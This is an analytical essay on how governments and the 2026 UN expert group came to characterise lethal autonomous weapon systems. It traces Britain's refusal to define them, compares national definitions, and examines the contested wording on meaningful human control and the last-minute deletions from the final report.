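In February 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence (2024) said in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* that it did not intend to adopt a definition "at this time". Some of its reasons concerned the merits of the proposal. It argued that existing law already prohibited the behaviour that worried the committee, and that the proposed wording was based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A weapon that its operators never allowed to act alone might still meet the definition because it was capable of doing so.

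That is a fair criticism of the word "can", but a drafter could have fixed the problem with an amendment. The ministry didn't suggest one, although it explained at some length in the same document what it meant by "context-appropriate" and "human involvement".

The ministry's other reasons were about the consequences of having any definition at all. It wrote that people in the debate tended to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this was "a threat to UK Defence interests", especially with Russia at war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to hold others back with legal instruments that they ignored at home. It concluded that Britain had to keep its "freedom of action to develop legal and responsible defensive capabilities".

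This is close to conclusive evidence of deliberate vagueness. After rejecting a specific wording, the government told Parliament in an official paper that the benefit it got from the gap was a reason for keeping it. The defence minister Lord Minto repeated the argument in a debate that April, saying that states that disregarded the law could use a definition to constrain responsible ones, and that a quick treaty would be "a gift to our adversaries" (Hansard, 2024).

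### What the British record supports

The 2024 refusal was almost certainly deliberate, since the government announced it, and a wish to avoid treaty limits was very likely a main reason. The ministry had been discussing the gap for years, so neither lack of time nor oversight can explain it. Honest disagreement about the concept probably played a part too, but that alone would not explain the remarks about freedom of action.

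None of this shows bad faith. A government that expects its enemies to break a treaty has a reason not to help write one, and the ministry gave that reason openly. The record also doesn't show that ministers left the term undefined to protect their pledge from awkward questions about Phalanx. Leaving it undefined did help them, but it might also have helped a government that had no such plan.

The evidence of deliberate vagueness is weaker for earlier years. The 2011 definition looks like an honest attempt to separate two words that people kept confusing. The decision to keep it in 2017 and 2018 is harder to judge. By then the ministry knew that the definition was unusual and that policy depended on it, so it probably kept the definition partly because it was convenient, but no document from those years contains an admission of motive like the one in the 2024 reply.

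Labour, then in opposition, disagreed with the government in the April debate. Its spokeswoman, Baroness Anderson, said that defence was "rarely an ideal area for ambiguity", though she accepted that a narrow definition could create legal problems. Labour took office three months later, and in September 2026, under its government, Britain did not block the GGE's characterisation of an autonomous weapon. The US government, which had also once thought a working definition unnecessary, had by then told the group that states' expectations were diverging because they lacked a shared understanding.

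Britain accepted the characterisation, which counts against the idea that it would resist any description of these weapons. But the characterisation is not a binding definition, and Britain's pledge covers only "fully" autonomous weapons. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the government repeats that it has no such weapons and will not develop them, and promises human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". It can keep both promises as long as it alone decides what "fully" means.

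## Why did states take until 2026 to describe an autonomous weapon, and what did they settle?

Britain was not the only country whose definition covered none of its own weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions that governments and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. France wrote in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist", and reserved the term for machines with no link at all to the military chain of command. Germany's 2020 definition covered only weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their use. Other definitions in the paper cover guns that navies have used since 1980.

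### Which weapons each definition covers

In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after someone activates it, with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers weapons that a person supervises and could override. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the 2023 version keeps the core of this definition. The 2023 version also has a "semi-autonomous" category for weapons meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

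The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions". These are selecting a target (including searching for and tracking it) and attacking it. The ICRC wanted its definition to cover some existing weapons, so that governments could study what makes those weapons acceptable.

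The 2017 Dutch definition is narrower. It covers only weapons that select targets matching criteria set beforehand, and only when a human has decided to deploy the weapon knowing that nobody could stop the attack after launch.

China's list, from 2018, has five features, and a weapon needs at least all five:

1. It is lethal.
2. It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
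3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

Three weapons show how much the definitions differ. The first is Phalanx, the ship's gun that British ministers struggled to classify, set to automatic mode. The second is a loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The third is a guided missile that an officer fires at one particular ship.

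| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Loitering munition that nobody can recall | Missile fired at a chosen ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2012 and 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICRC, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands, 2017 | No, if the crew can stop it | Yes | No |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No |

An old-fashioned landmine comes closer to China's definition than either Phalanx or the Harpy. It kills without human intervention, nobody can call it off, and it doesn't distinguish between a soldier and a child. It falls outside the definition only because it doesn't learn. The fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, makes the definition nearly useless as the basis for a ban, because international humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. When China supported a ban on weapons with all five features, it gave up nothing the law still allowed.

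The Chinese army had used a much broader definition in 2011. It covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The weapon did not have to be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

The purpose of each document probably explains part of the difference. The US definition is in a directive on how the department's own forces develop and use such weapons, and the directive does not ban weapons that meet the definition. China offered its list in talks where many governments wanted a prohibition, so it might have to give up any weapon the list covered.

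### Why some states called a definition premature

At the first informal UN talks in 2014, many speakers thought it was too early to write a definition. But the record of that meeting, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, already mentions "the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention" as a relevant element. The group's 2017 report includes a view that starting work on definitions was "premature or unhelpful", but doesn't name anyone who held it.

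Russia made a similar argument in a working paper against preventive restrictions. It called autonomous weapons a complex and wide class and said humankind's current understanding of them was "rather approximate". The group's 2018 report gives a more specific reason for caution. Autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it changes as technology advances, and one weapon can steer with a lot of autonomy but fire with very little. A technical threshold would therefore be hard to set.

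Neither this nor the British worry about fast-changing technology is a reason to avoid describing a weapon by what it does. In 2017 Norway said it had not settled on a legal definition, but it still described a fully autonomous weapon as one that searches for, identifies and attacks targets with lethal force without a human operator intervening. It excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time, which probably include Phalanx.

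In 2019 the whole group agreed that autonomous functions in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" were among the essential characteristics of these weapons, so most of the vocabulary of the 2026 text was available seven years earlier. But the 2019 wording used "or", which meant that software that only identifies targets could count. Taddeo and Blanchard also used "or" in their own proposed definition. The Chair's drafts used "and", which requires a system to identify, select and engage a target, and so leaves out targeting software that only advises a human.

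### From "integrated" to "operating together"

The opening description in the Chair's rolling text changed repeatedly between 2024 and 2026.

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does | Who does not intervene | Reference to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2025 | "integrated combination" | Selects and engages | "human user" | "Lethal" means able to kill a person |
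| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | Identifies, selects and engages | "human operator" | "Lethal" has no definition |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated" components | The same | "a human operating the system" | The same |
| 31 August 2026 | Components "that operate together" | The same | "a human being operating the system" | "with lethal force" |
| 4 September 2026 | Components "operating together" | Is capable of doing all three | The same | "in a way that results in loss of life" |

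The argument over "integrated" was about weapons spread over several machines. Russia said the description should also cover systems whose sensors, command and weapons are in separate units, according to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 31 August. Mexico also wanted to make clear that the parts need not be physically joined. The United States shared the aim but said "functionally integrated" did not work for it, and suggested referring to components "whose integrated functions" enable the system to act. That afternoon the Chair replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together", saying this kept the meaning but avoided a term that delegations might understand differently. Britain preferred the new wording because "functionally integrated" had no understood definition.

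"Identify" was ambiguous. Varella reports that in September 2025 some delegates took it to mean drawing up a target profile, such as the shape and heat signature of a tank, while others took it to mean recognising a tank that fits the profile. Under the first reading, the definition would cover only weapons that could draw up their own profiles, which would exclude most of the weapons that worried the group. The Chair put the word back in December and added a subparagraph to block the first reading. Under the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Acheson reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) that some observers thought this subparagraph inadequate.

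The same December draft changed "user" to "operator", which affects whose involvement can keep a weapon from counting as autonomous. A general who orders an attack and a ministry that buys the weapon both use it in some sense, but neither operates it. The later phrase, "a human being operating the system", makes it harder to argue that a weapon somebody once programmed is therefore not autonomous. Paul Lincoln, the British official, made roughly that argument about Phalanx in 2023.

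States spent the most time debating the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep it because it is in the group's mandate. More states thought it unnecessary. They pointed out that the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that autonomous weapons can also wound people and destroy buildings. The Chair's compromise kept "lethal" in the name and added a clause so that non-lethal use does not exclude a weapon from the description.

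In the last week, Russia wanted the words "causing death to a person" in the main sentence of the compromise, and the United States wanted "with lethal force". When the Chair added the American phrase, Panama asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would now fall outside the description. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, the Chair replied that he needed the phrase to get consensus and that the clause on non-lethal use protected Panama's position, and he asked delegates only whether they could live with it.

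Russia then objected that international law does not define "lethal force" and suggested "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact". The Chair replied that a description should not depend on a result, since nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until it has been used. But four days later the group adopted wording about a result, which is closer to the Russian suggestion than to the American one. The public transcripts do not show who asked for the final change.

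### What paragraph 25 contains

Delegates were still working on the text on the evening of 4 September when the Chair proposed that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom for finishing after a deadline. The session ended in the early hours of the next day. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed to the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreement by consensus means that none of them objected.

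Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". Together they must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it "in a way that results in loss of life", all without an operator intervening. Of the three subparagraphs that accompany this description, the first deals with human choice of targets, the second deals with uses that do not kill, and the third allows the description to be changed later.

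Under the first subparagraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human designed it, programmed it or determined a set of potential targets. But the subparagraph also excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target" or a specific group of targets, which keeps ordinary guided missiles out of the definition.

Pakistan saw a problem with the text's reference to groups of targets. Suppose an officer sends a munition to destroy any tanks it finds in an area 50 kilometres wide over the next six hours. If "the tanks in that area" are a specific group of targets, the officer has determined the group and the munition is not an autonomous weapon. Yet it is the kind of weapon states had been discussing for a decade. The ICRC proposed moving one word so that the text would read "group of specific targets". The Chair refused because a group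 of individually chosen targets is just several targets, so the word "group" would add nothing.

Brazil also pointed out that an officer may choose a specific target, but if the munition then searches for it for two days, the target may have moved next to a school. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The Chair proposed the wording "the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can fix exactly when even an ordinary torpedo will hit a moving ship, and Britain suggested "circumstances" instead.

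Before the adoption, the Chair read several understandings into the record, according to the United Nations transcript. In one, the Chair answered Pakistan by explaining that a specific group is one the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the machine decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon still fits the description. The understandings did not address Brazil's point about time.

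Under this reading, paragraph 25 covers the loitering munition and leaves out the missile fired at a chosen ship. It probably also covers Phalanx in automatic mode, since a gun that can shoot down a missile can presumably shoot down a piloted aircraft. Czechia had warned against wording that would automatically cover air and missile defences, but the third subparagraph allows states to exclude types of weapon later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the report, but counts the characterisation among the report's positive elements.

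### Capability, purpose and white phosphorus

The Chair's other main understanding was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A weapon that could kill people is therefore included even when it is used to destroy an empty truck. The designers' intent and the weapon's primary function make no difference. The Chair added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

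China had made the most explicit of these proposals on 31 August, asking to limit the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that the text might otherwise cover a machine meant mainly to mark targets or light up a battlefield, if that machine could hit and kill somebody in extreme circumstances. The Chair replied with the example of the 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot down aircraft but which soldiers found very effective against tanks.

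The weapons convention already has a definition based on purpose. Its Protocol III, from 1980, restricts incendiary weapons, which it defines as those "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It exempts munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as those for smoke, signalling or illumination. White phosphorus catches fire on contact with air and causes terrible burns, but armies commonly use it in shells made to produce smokescreens. Such a shell falls outside Protocol III because of what its makers designed it for, even if troops fire it at people in order to burn them. (Other rules, including the ban on attacking civilians, still apply.)

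A purpose test for autonomous weapons would create the same gap. Suppose a company sells an autonomous drone for destroying vehicles. Most military vehicles have people in them, so the drone will kill, but the company can truthfully say that it designed the drone to destroy vehicles. China's wording would therefore exclude the drone from the description, while the adopted wording includes it because it is capable of killing.

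India favoured "designed to" but distinguished it from "primarily designed to", which it said had led to "different views and litigation". Dropping "primarily" would help with a weapon designed for two purposes, but not with the 88-millimetre gun, whose designers intended only one.

China's concern about lighting up a battlefield has less force than it first seems. A machine that drops flares may kill someone by accident, but it does not identify, select and engage a target. Requiring those three functions already excludes most equipment that is dangerous only by accident.

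Capability is also easier to check than intention, though not always easy. A state could install software that requires an officer to approve each shot, then remove it in wartime with an update. Without seeing the code, outsiders could hardly tell whether the weapon was "capable" of acting alone before the update. Türkiye said on the last day that nothing in the report should require states to share source code.

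### One clause, two readings

Türkiye said for the record that it understands paragraph 25 to be "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings". It also said that the report's elements create no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Others largely agreed on the first point. The Chair called the paragraph a "working characterization", and Pakistan had told the group that it was not a definition and did not by itself prohibit or permit anything. France and Chile also stressed that the paragraph does not decide which weapons states should restrict.

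But Pakistan and Türkiye wanted different things from the third subparagraph, which leaves the description open to change. Pakistan valued it because it let states adopt an imperfect description now and improve it "in the negotiations that follow". Türkiye, which doesn't want those negotiations to produce a treaty, cited the same subparagraph as a reason the description commits nobody. This is a fairly pure case of constructive ambiguity. Neither government misled the other, since both explained their reading in public before the adoption.

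The Chair's understandings may be fragile for a similar reason. They answer some important questions about paragraph 25, but he gave them in a statement from the podium. No delegation challenged them afterwards in the public meeting. If states negotiate a treaty, those that favour a broad description will probably cite the statement, while others may reply that they accepted the paragraph but not the Chair's explanation of it.

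### A missile battery and its weather station

In October 2026 Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, called the new wording a "mixed success" in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on EJIL: Talk!. He doubted the Chair's claim that "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated".

His example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not functionally integrated with it and fell outside the earlier drafts. But the station and the battery may well be "operating together".

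The difference grows when a weapon is part of a network. Suppose a country defends a bay with a missile battery, a military radar, two camera drones and a server that compares images with profiles of enemy ships. A weather station helps the missiles correct for wind. A harbour radar normally directs fishing boats and ferries, but the server can use its data if the military radar fails.

On Monday an officer picks out one landing craft in the pictures and orders an attack on it. The network guides the missile. Paragraph 25 does not cover this use, because a person carrying out the attack has determined the specific target.

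On Tuesday the officer tells the network to attack any enemy landing craft that enters the bay before midnight. A drone finds one, the server matches it to a profile and the battery fires. The machines have selected the particular craft from within the officer's category, so on the Chair's understanding the description applies.

The equipment was the same on Monday and Tuesday. The main sentence of paragraph 25 is about what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. The exclusion partly addresses the British ministry's 2024 complaint that a definition based on capability would cover weapons that their operators never let act alone. But it also means an inspector could not classify the network just by examining it.

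On Wednesday the enemy destroys the military radar, and the server switches to the harbour radar, which now helps to find targets. The harbour radar therefore seems to be a component operating together with the missiles. It may even have been one on Tuesday, when it was only capable of helping. In Sari's analysis, the combination that makes up the weapon can change in a network like this, and it may be impossible to determine in advance.

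Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British campaign group takes its name, requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. If the harbour radar is part of a weapon system, they may have to include it in that review. A lawyer who wanted a thorough review could welcome this, since a faulty radar could send a missile into a ferry, but a government would probably not want to review every sensor on its coast. Sari thinks the breadth is not necessarily a flaw, but that it is unclear whether states intended it.

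His earlier working paper deals with another open word, "select". On Tuesday the officer selected landing craft as a category and the network selected one craft, so both took part in selecting the target. Sari therefore argues that a definition should depend less on how it joins "identify", "select" and "engage" and more on how people and machines divide the work. The Chair's distinction between a category and a particular formation is a step in that direction.

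### Who wanted the gaps?

The United States had a workable description of an autonomous weapon in 2012, and the core of it was in the UN record by 2014, so ignorance doesn't work as the main explanation for the delay. Uncertainty about the details is more plausible. Delegates were still finding real problems in the last week, such as Brazil's example of a munition that searches for days, and many of them were willing to accept imperfect wording.

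Varella suspected in 2025 that some of the states defending "lethal" wanted to prolong the talks indefinitely or produce a text that covered very few weapons, though she allowed that others might have honest technical reasons. The first suspicion now looks weaker, because these states accepted a description a year later. Russia had even argued for covering weapons spread over several units, which makes the text broader. The second suspicion was reasonable, since "causing death to a person" would have narrowed the main sentence. The capability reading limits that narrowing, however, because few weapons can wound people or wreck vehicles without also being able to kill.

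China's record is the clearest evidence of an interest in a narrow definition. Its army's broader 2011 definition shows that it could describe these weapons without requiring them to be unstoppable or indiscriminate. In 2026 China proposed a purpose test and the deletion of the sentence that keeps pre-programmed weapons within the description, arguing that too wide a scope would hold back future technologies. That is close to an admission that it wanted room to develop weapons. But it openly proposed wording to make the text narrower, not vaguer. It also warned that too narrow a scope would leave loopholes, and in the end it did not block a description it had called too broad.

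"Operating together" looks more like the by-product of a compromise than a deliberate attempt to cover weather stations. Nothing in the public debate suggests that anyone chose it for that purpose. The Chair introduced this looser phrase late, in public, to replace one that several delegations disliked for different reasons. Australia said the text was not meant to cover systems that merely supply information to a weapon. India had pointed out that morning that the components are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones, so delegates had some warning of the problem Sari later described.

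States probably took so long because some governments, like Britain in 2024, feared that a definition would lead to a ban. The 2026 text reduced that risk because it attached no prohibition to the description and left states free to revise it. Russia could accept the text and still tell a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument by then. If a treaty used the same description, a country with a radar in its harbour would have a much stronger reason to argue about the meaning of "operating together".

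## What does "meaningful human control" require, and why is the phrase missing from the UN text?

Paragraph 25 helps a government work out whether the radar in its harbour is part of an autonomous weapon, but it does not cover what officers must do when they use such a weapon. Campaigners have long argued that people must keep "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, originally as "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

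In a 2016 paper for UN delegates, Article 36 started from two premises. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second was that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantial sense. The group used "meaningful" for the threshold between this and real control, and admitted that it had not said where the threshold lies. It wrote that the word mainly indicates that the necessary form of control "requires further definition in policy discourse".

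Article 36 clearly left the term open on purpose. It wanted governments to argue about the threshold and then settle it, which is nearly the opposite of what a company wants when it leaves a term open so that it can judge itself. When critics called "meaningful" vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" were no better. It also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because states had not invented it.

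The paper proposes four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it.
- Those people have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings.
- A person makes a timely judgement and, where necessary, can still intervene.
- Someone is accountable, including those who build and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

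Its most concrete claim is that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches a larger area for longer gives its commander less control, because more can change after launch. Suppose that, on average, one civilian vehicle enters every 10 square kilometres each hour. If a munition searches 5 square kilometres for ten minutes, a new vehicle will enter the search area in about one attack in twelve. If it searches 500 square kilometres for six hours, about 300 vehicles that the commander did not know about at launch will enter.

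Article 36 also worried that international humanitarian law does not say how large an "attack" can be. The law requires commanders to judge each attack, and to call it off if the target turns out to be civilian. If a commander can treat a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal judgement covers everything the machines hit that week. Existing law, which the large military powers commonly argue is enough, therefore also depends on an undefined term.

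### Attempts to fill in the word

In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre began with how people control existing weapons. They proposed that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the use is lawful. Designers should also have tested the weapon, and its operators should have had proper training. A sailor who fires a homing torpedo can meet these conditions even though he cannot call it back. "Enough" and "proper" remain undefined, but an investigator would at least know which test results and training records to ask for.

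In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

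Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks but spare any crew that surrenders. If the munition recognises tanks but not white flags, and nobody can recall it, it fails the tracking condition, because the commander's reason for sparing the crew does not affect what it does. It fails the tracing condition if the commander never understood how it picks targets and its engineers never foresaw its use in a town. Neither condition requires a person to trigger each strike, and a drone pilot who approves every strike from a misleading screen could fail both. The account explains well what control is for, but it would be harder to use in an inspection, because a system can respond to some reasons and not others, and the two conditions do not specify how many are enough.

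In 2020, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed something closer to a rule. They adapted the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, which runs from a person selecting every target to a machine selecting and attacking targets on its own after someone sets the mission's goals. By default, a person would choose the targets, with or without suggestions from software. States could agree to less control for particular weapons and uses, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it. An outsider could check whether a state had kept to the default. But states would have to negotiate the exceptions, and they would probably disagree about the same weapons as before.

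The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 for tolerating the imprecision for a while. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else could support "meaningful human control" because it was so loose, and this gave them a shared starting point while the technology developed. But she warned that a vague new standard might weaken older, stricter duties if, for example, a commander could defend an unlawful attack by pointing out that a human had been in control. She therefore proposed that the phrase never be read to require less than existing humanitarian law does. That minimum is itself uncertain, because states also disagree about what the law requires when a machine selects the target.

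### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" permits

The United States never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, has instead required that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Judgement and control do not always go together. An officer might study a column of tanks for an hour, weigh the risk to a nearby village and launch a munition that nobody can recall. She has used a good deal of judgement but has no control after the launch. Another officer might have a stop button but approve each target within five seconds, so he has control while using very little judgement. In a 2018 paper for the UN group, the United States used a case like the second to argue that focusing on control obscures the real question of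 whether machines do what commanders intend. Article 36 had objected to the same kind of case. The two disagree more about the first officer, because her judgement before the launch can be enough under the American standard.

The directive therefore does not ban any category of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each target. Instead, senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon decides what is "appropriate" for each weapon. It may apply a strict standard, but a foreign government or campaign group has no way to show that its decision was wrong.

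That flexibility is deliberate. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a UN session in March 2026 at which several states wanted binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. The American delegation restated its old position and would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

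The American standard may be changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, around the deadline.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites an earlier Post report that the US military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many people could have worked at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but it does show why Article 36 worried about the person pressing the button. Paragraph 25 doesn't apply to software that only suggests targets, so even a strict definition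 of control in the UN text would not cover this use.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The UN group needed a formula that did not force anyone to choose between "judgement" and "control". From November 2024 the Chair's drafts used both, with "context-appropriate" where campaigners wanted "meaningful". This was much closer to the American adjective, "appropriate". Article 36 had argued against such wording in 2016 because "appropriate" ties the standard to a context, whereas "meaningful" is general. If an enemy jams every radio link, for example, a government could argue that the appropriate amount of control after launch is none.

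Campaigners did not push very hard for their own phrase. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* treated the two formulas as alternatives and said that the characterisation mattered more than the specific term. It objected that the draft told states to exercise judgement and control but did not prohibit weapons that inherently leave no room for it. With only that duty, a state could keep such a weapon and argue later about whether it had used it properly.

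The draft final report that the Chair circulated in July contained much of what Article 36 had wanted. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses the draft by paragraph. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for exercising them. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, so that people could foresee what a weapon would do and later find out why it had done it. Paragraph 32 prohibited using these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC thought the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and warned states against losing the detail in paragraph 36.

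The July draft lacked a limit that had appeared in the December 2025 draft, which would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but not if it is taking children home from school that afternoon. A tank remains a military object, so a machine that attacks only tanks is less likely to hit something that has stopped being a lawful target. The July draft also had no ban on weapons that target people, and in August the ICRC asked states to add both the restriction and the ban.

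The phrase "meaningful human control" was missing from the draft by the second day of the final session, but Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from that day, still praised the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force. The campaigners could accept the phrase's absence.

### The last two days

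On the morning of Thursday 3 September the Chair circulated a revision. He had removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, after the dispute over "shall" and "should". Some delegations objected that predictability and the related terms were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation, but he kept the passage and added explanations of what they meant. The text also now asked states to ensure that an operator could understand a weapon, since nobody can guarantee that the operator does.

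Several delegations at that meeting called the draft barely acceptable, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland called it the "minimum substantive basis" and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium said that any further changes should strengthen the text. Russia wanted "fine-tuning". The United States was content with the structure and said the main work left was to make sure the text stated the law accurately, which it called a technical exercise.

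The Chair then moved the paragraphs on human judgement and control to an informal meeting that evening. He had announced informal sessions at the start of the week, so meeting in private was not in itself a manoeuvre by the United States or Russia. Because the meeting was closed, the public record contains little about the most important changes.

The Washington Post reported on the talks on 26 September, citing documents and three unnamed people who knew about them. According to IANS's summary of the story, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, with cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The two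 delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. Yu adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up, and one source called the process "a death of a thousand cuts".

Public statements support the main points. Austria complained of late changes by a few delegations. Panama told the same preparatory meeting that the report lacked ethical considerations and some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Austria did not name the delegations, but Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States.

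| Subject | Drafts of July to 3 September | Report adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Required, with specific measures for exercising them | Still required for compliance with the law, but with less practical guidance |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | Gone |
| Traceability and explainability | Required | Gone, though people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects |
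| Human review of targets identified by AI | Required in some form | Gone |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Gone |
| Manufacture, design and development | Included in July; the Chair cut the paragraph on manufacturing on 3 September | No reference to design or development |
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Prohibited | Restrictions remain |
| Legal framework | International law in general | Mainly international humanitarian law |

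The narrower legal framework matters most outside war. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC fears that armies' autonomous weapons will eventually reach police forces.

The provision on reviewing targets is difficult to assess from the newspaper summaries. If it required a person to check every target, nobody could have used the weapons in paragraph 25 autonomously, and it is hard to see why the United States would have accepted it until the last day. If it only required someone to approve the kinds of target in advance, it would have ruled out very little, and cutting it would matter less than the headlines implied.

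The other deletions are easier to judge, because "predictable, reliable and transparent technology" was the first of Article 36's four elements in 2016. States could have left out the word "meaningful" without much loss, as Article 36 had pointed out when it listed the alternatives. But on the last day the group deleted part of the proposed answer to what makes control meaningful. "Predictable" is vague too, and under the July draft weapons had to be only "adequately" predictable. Still, a court or a review board could have asked for test results and compared them with what happened in an attack.

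The remaining wording may also contain a new ambiguity. When the Chair and the American delegate described the result a week later, according to the United Nations transcript, they spoke of "control and human judgment". In the older formula, "human judgement and control", "human" covers both nouns. In the new order it can be read as covering only judgement, which would allow a machine to exercise control. Italy said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which is also open to broad interpretation. These are spoken summaries in an automatic transcript, so the word order is weak evidence. France said at the same meeting that the report reaffirmed human control.

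### Why the United States and Russia wanted the cuts

Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions, but diplomats had given some reasons in public.

The American reason was legal accuracy. Humanitarian law does not use the word "explainable", and no treaty requires weapons to be traceable. If a UN report listed these as requirements of existing law, other governments or a court could hold a government to them even if it had never agreed to them. The American delegate also pointed out on 3 September that states in the room belonged to different treaties. The United States, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the rules on attacks that Article 36 relies on. The Chair, a lawyer, agreed that the group had to get the law right but warned against overdoing it.

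This is a good argument for rewording the paragraph. The drafters could have listed predictability as good practice and said that this was not a statement of existing law. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the United States proposed similar wording and states that wanted a firm requirement resisted it. Austria and its allies may have preferred to omit predictability rather than make it sound optional, a concern they also had about "should" in the manufacturing paragraph.

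Russia told the preparatory meeting that it already saw "big advantages" in these weapons and thought they could reduce the harm war does. It also wants each state to choose its own form of human control, which leaves little room for a shared list of measures, whatever its wording. India, which also opposes quick new rules, warned against stigmatising the technology or hindering legitimate research.

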